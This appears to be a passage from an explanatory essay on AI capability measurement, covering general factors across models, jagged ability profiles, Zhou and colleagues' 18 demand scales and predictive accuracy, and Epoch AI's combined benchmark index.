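A common factor also doesn't show how able the models are. Psychologists find g among people at every level of ability, and a group of very weak models could have a strong common factor too. Gignac has proposed using the term AGI for this pattern of correlations instead of for human-level performance. That is consistent with how psychologists use "general intelligence", but models could then have AGI and still fail most tasks. Ilić and Gignac avoided the term AGI for their own factor, partly because none of their tests covered spatial ability.

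The evidence for jagged profiles is strong, although comparing percentages on different benchmarks is a poor way to show them. Fourati found that four models from 2025 scored unevenly across 17 benchmarks, but some of the unevenness may come from differences in the benchmarks' difficulty. A comparison with people is more convincing. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which very few people could solve, yet its successor still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

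### Eighteen scales instead of one

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues decided in advance which abilities to measure instead of extracting them from correlations. Their 18 scales include logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and understanding other people's minds. Two of the scales measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which affect difficulty but aren't abilities in the usual sense. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

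The researchers described each level of demand, from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A puzzle about where someone will look for an object that another person has moved might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for arithmetic. On a sample of questions, the average correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and those agreed on by five people was 0.86.

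To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much of it as of any other ability. They plot the model's success rate on these questions against the level of demand, and its score is their estimate of the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average accuracy on the test from 62% to below 40%, but its score would still be 4.3. The score also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, whereas the results of factor analysis do.

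The 15 models ranked differently on different abilities. Larger models generally had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, arithmetic and understanding minds, even when fairly small. The result for understanding minds is based on only about 300 questions. Still, if size mainly raises knowledge and reasoning training mainly raises logic, a single ability can't explain both effects. This is better evidence for a profile of separate abilities than the drop in Krakauer's percentages.

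Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They scored these predictions by how often a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the wording of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79.

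Good predictions of this kind don't require 18 separate abilities. Some questions are harder than others for almost every model, so a single difficulty scale might achieve much of the accuracy. Some of the 18 ratings also overlap heavily, and Zhou and colleagues report that six of them predict almost as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team says that one dimension has limited predictive power. The most useful test would compare one overall difficulty rating, six scales and all 18 on tasks that weren't used to train any of the predictors.

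Whether a single number is accurate enough depends on its use. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the standard deviation of scores on a typical test was about 20 percentage points. If a general factor explains 66% of the variance, it predicts a score with a typical error of about 20 × √0.34, or 12 points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 2023 model from a 2026 model, but not to choose between two models that differ by five points.

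Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its index so that it can compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to become too easy. It warns that highly specialized models can score low even if they are very capable in their own field. The index is also least helpful to a customer choosing between two models with similar overall scores, because their remaining differences are mostly specific to particular tasks. If the purchasing agency faces this choice, it should test both models on negotiation.
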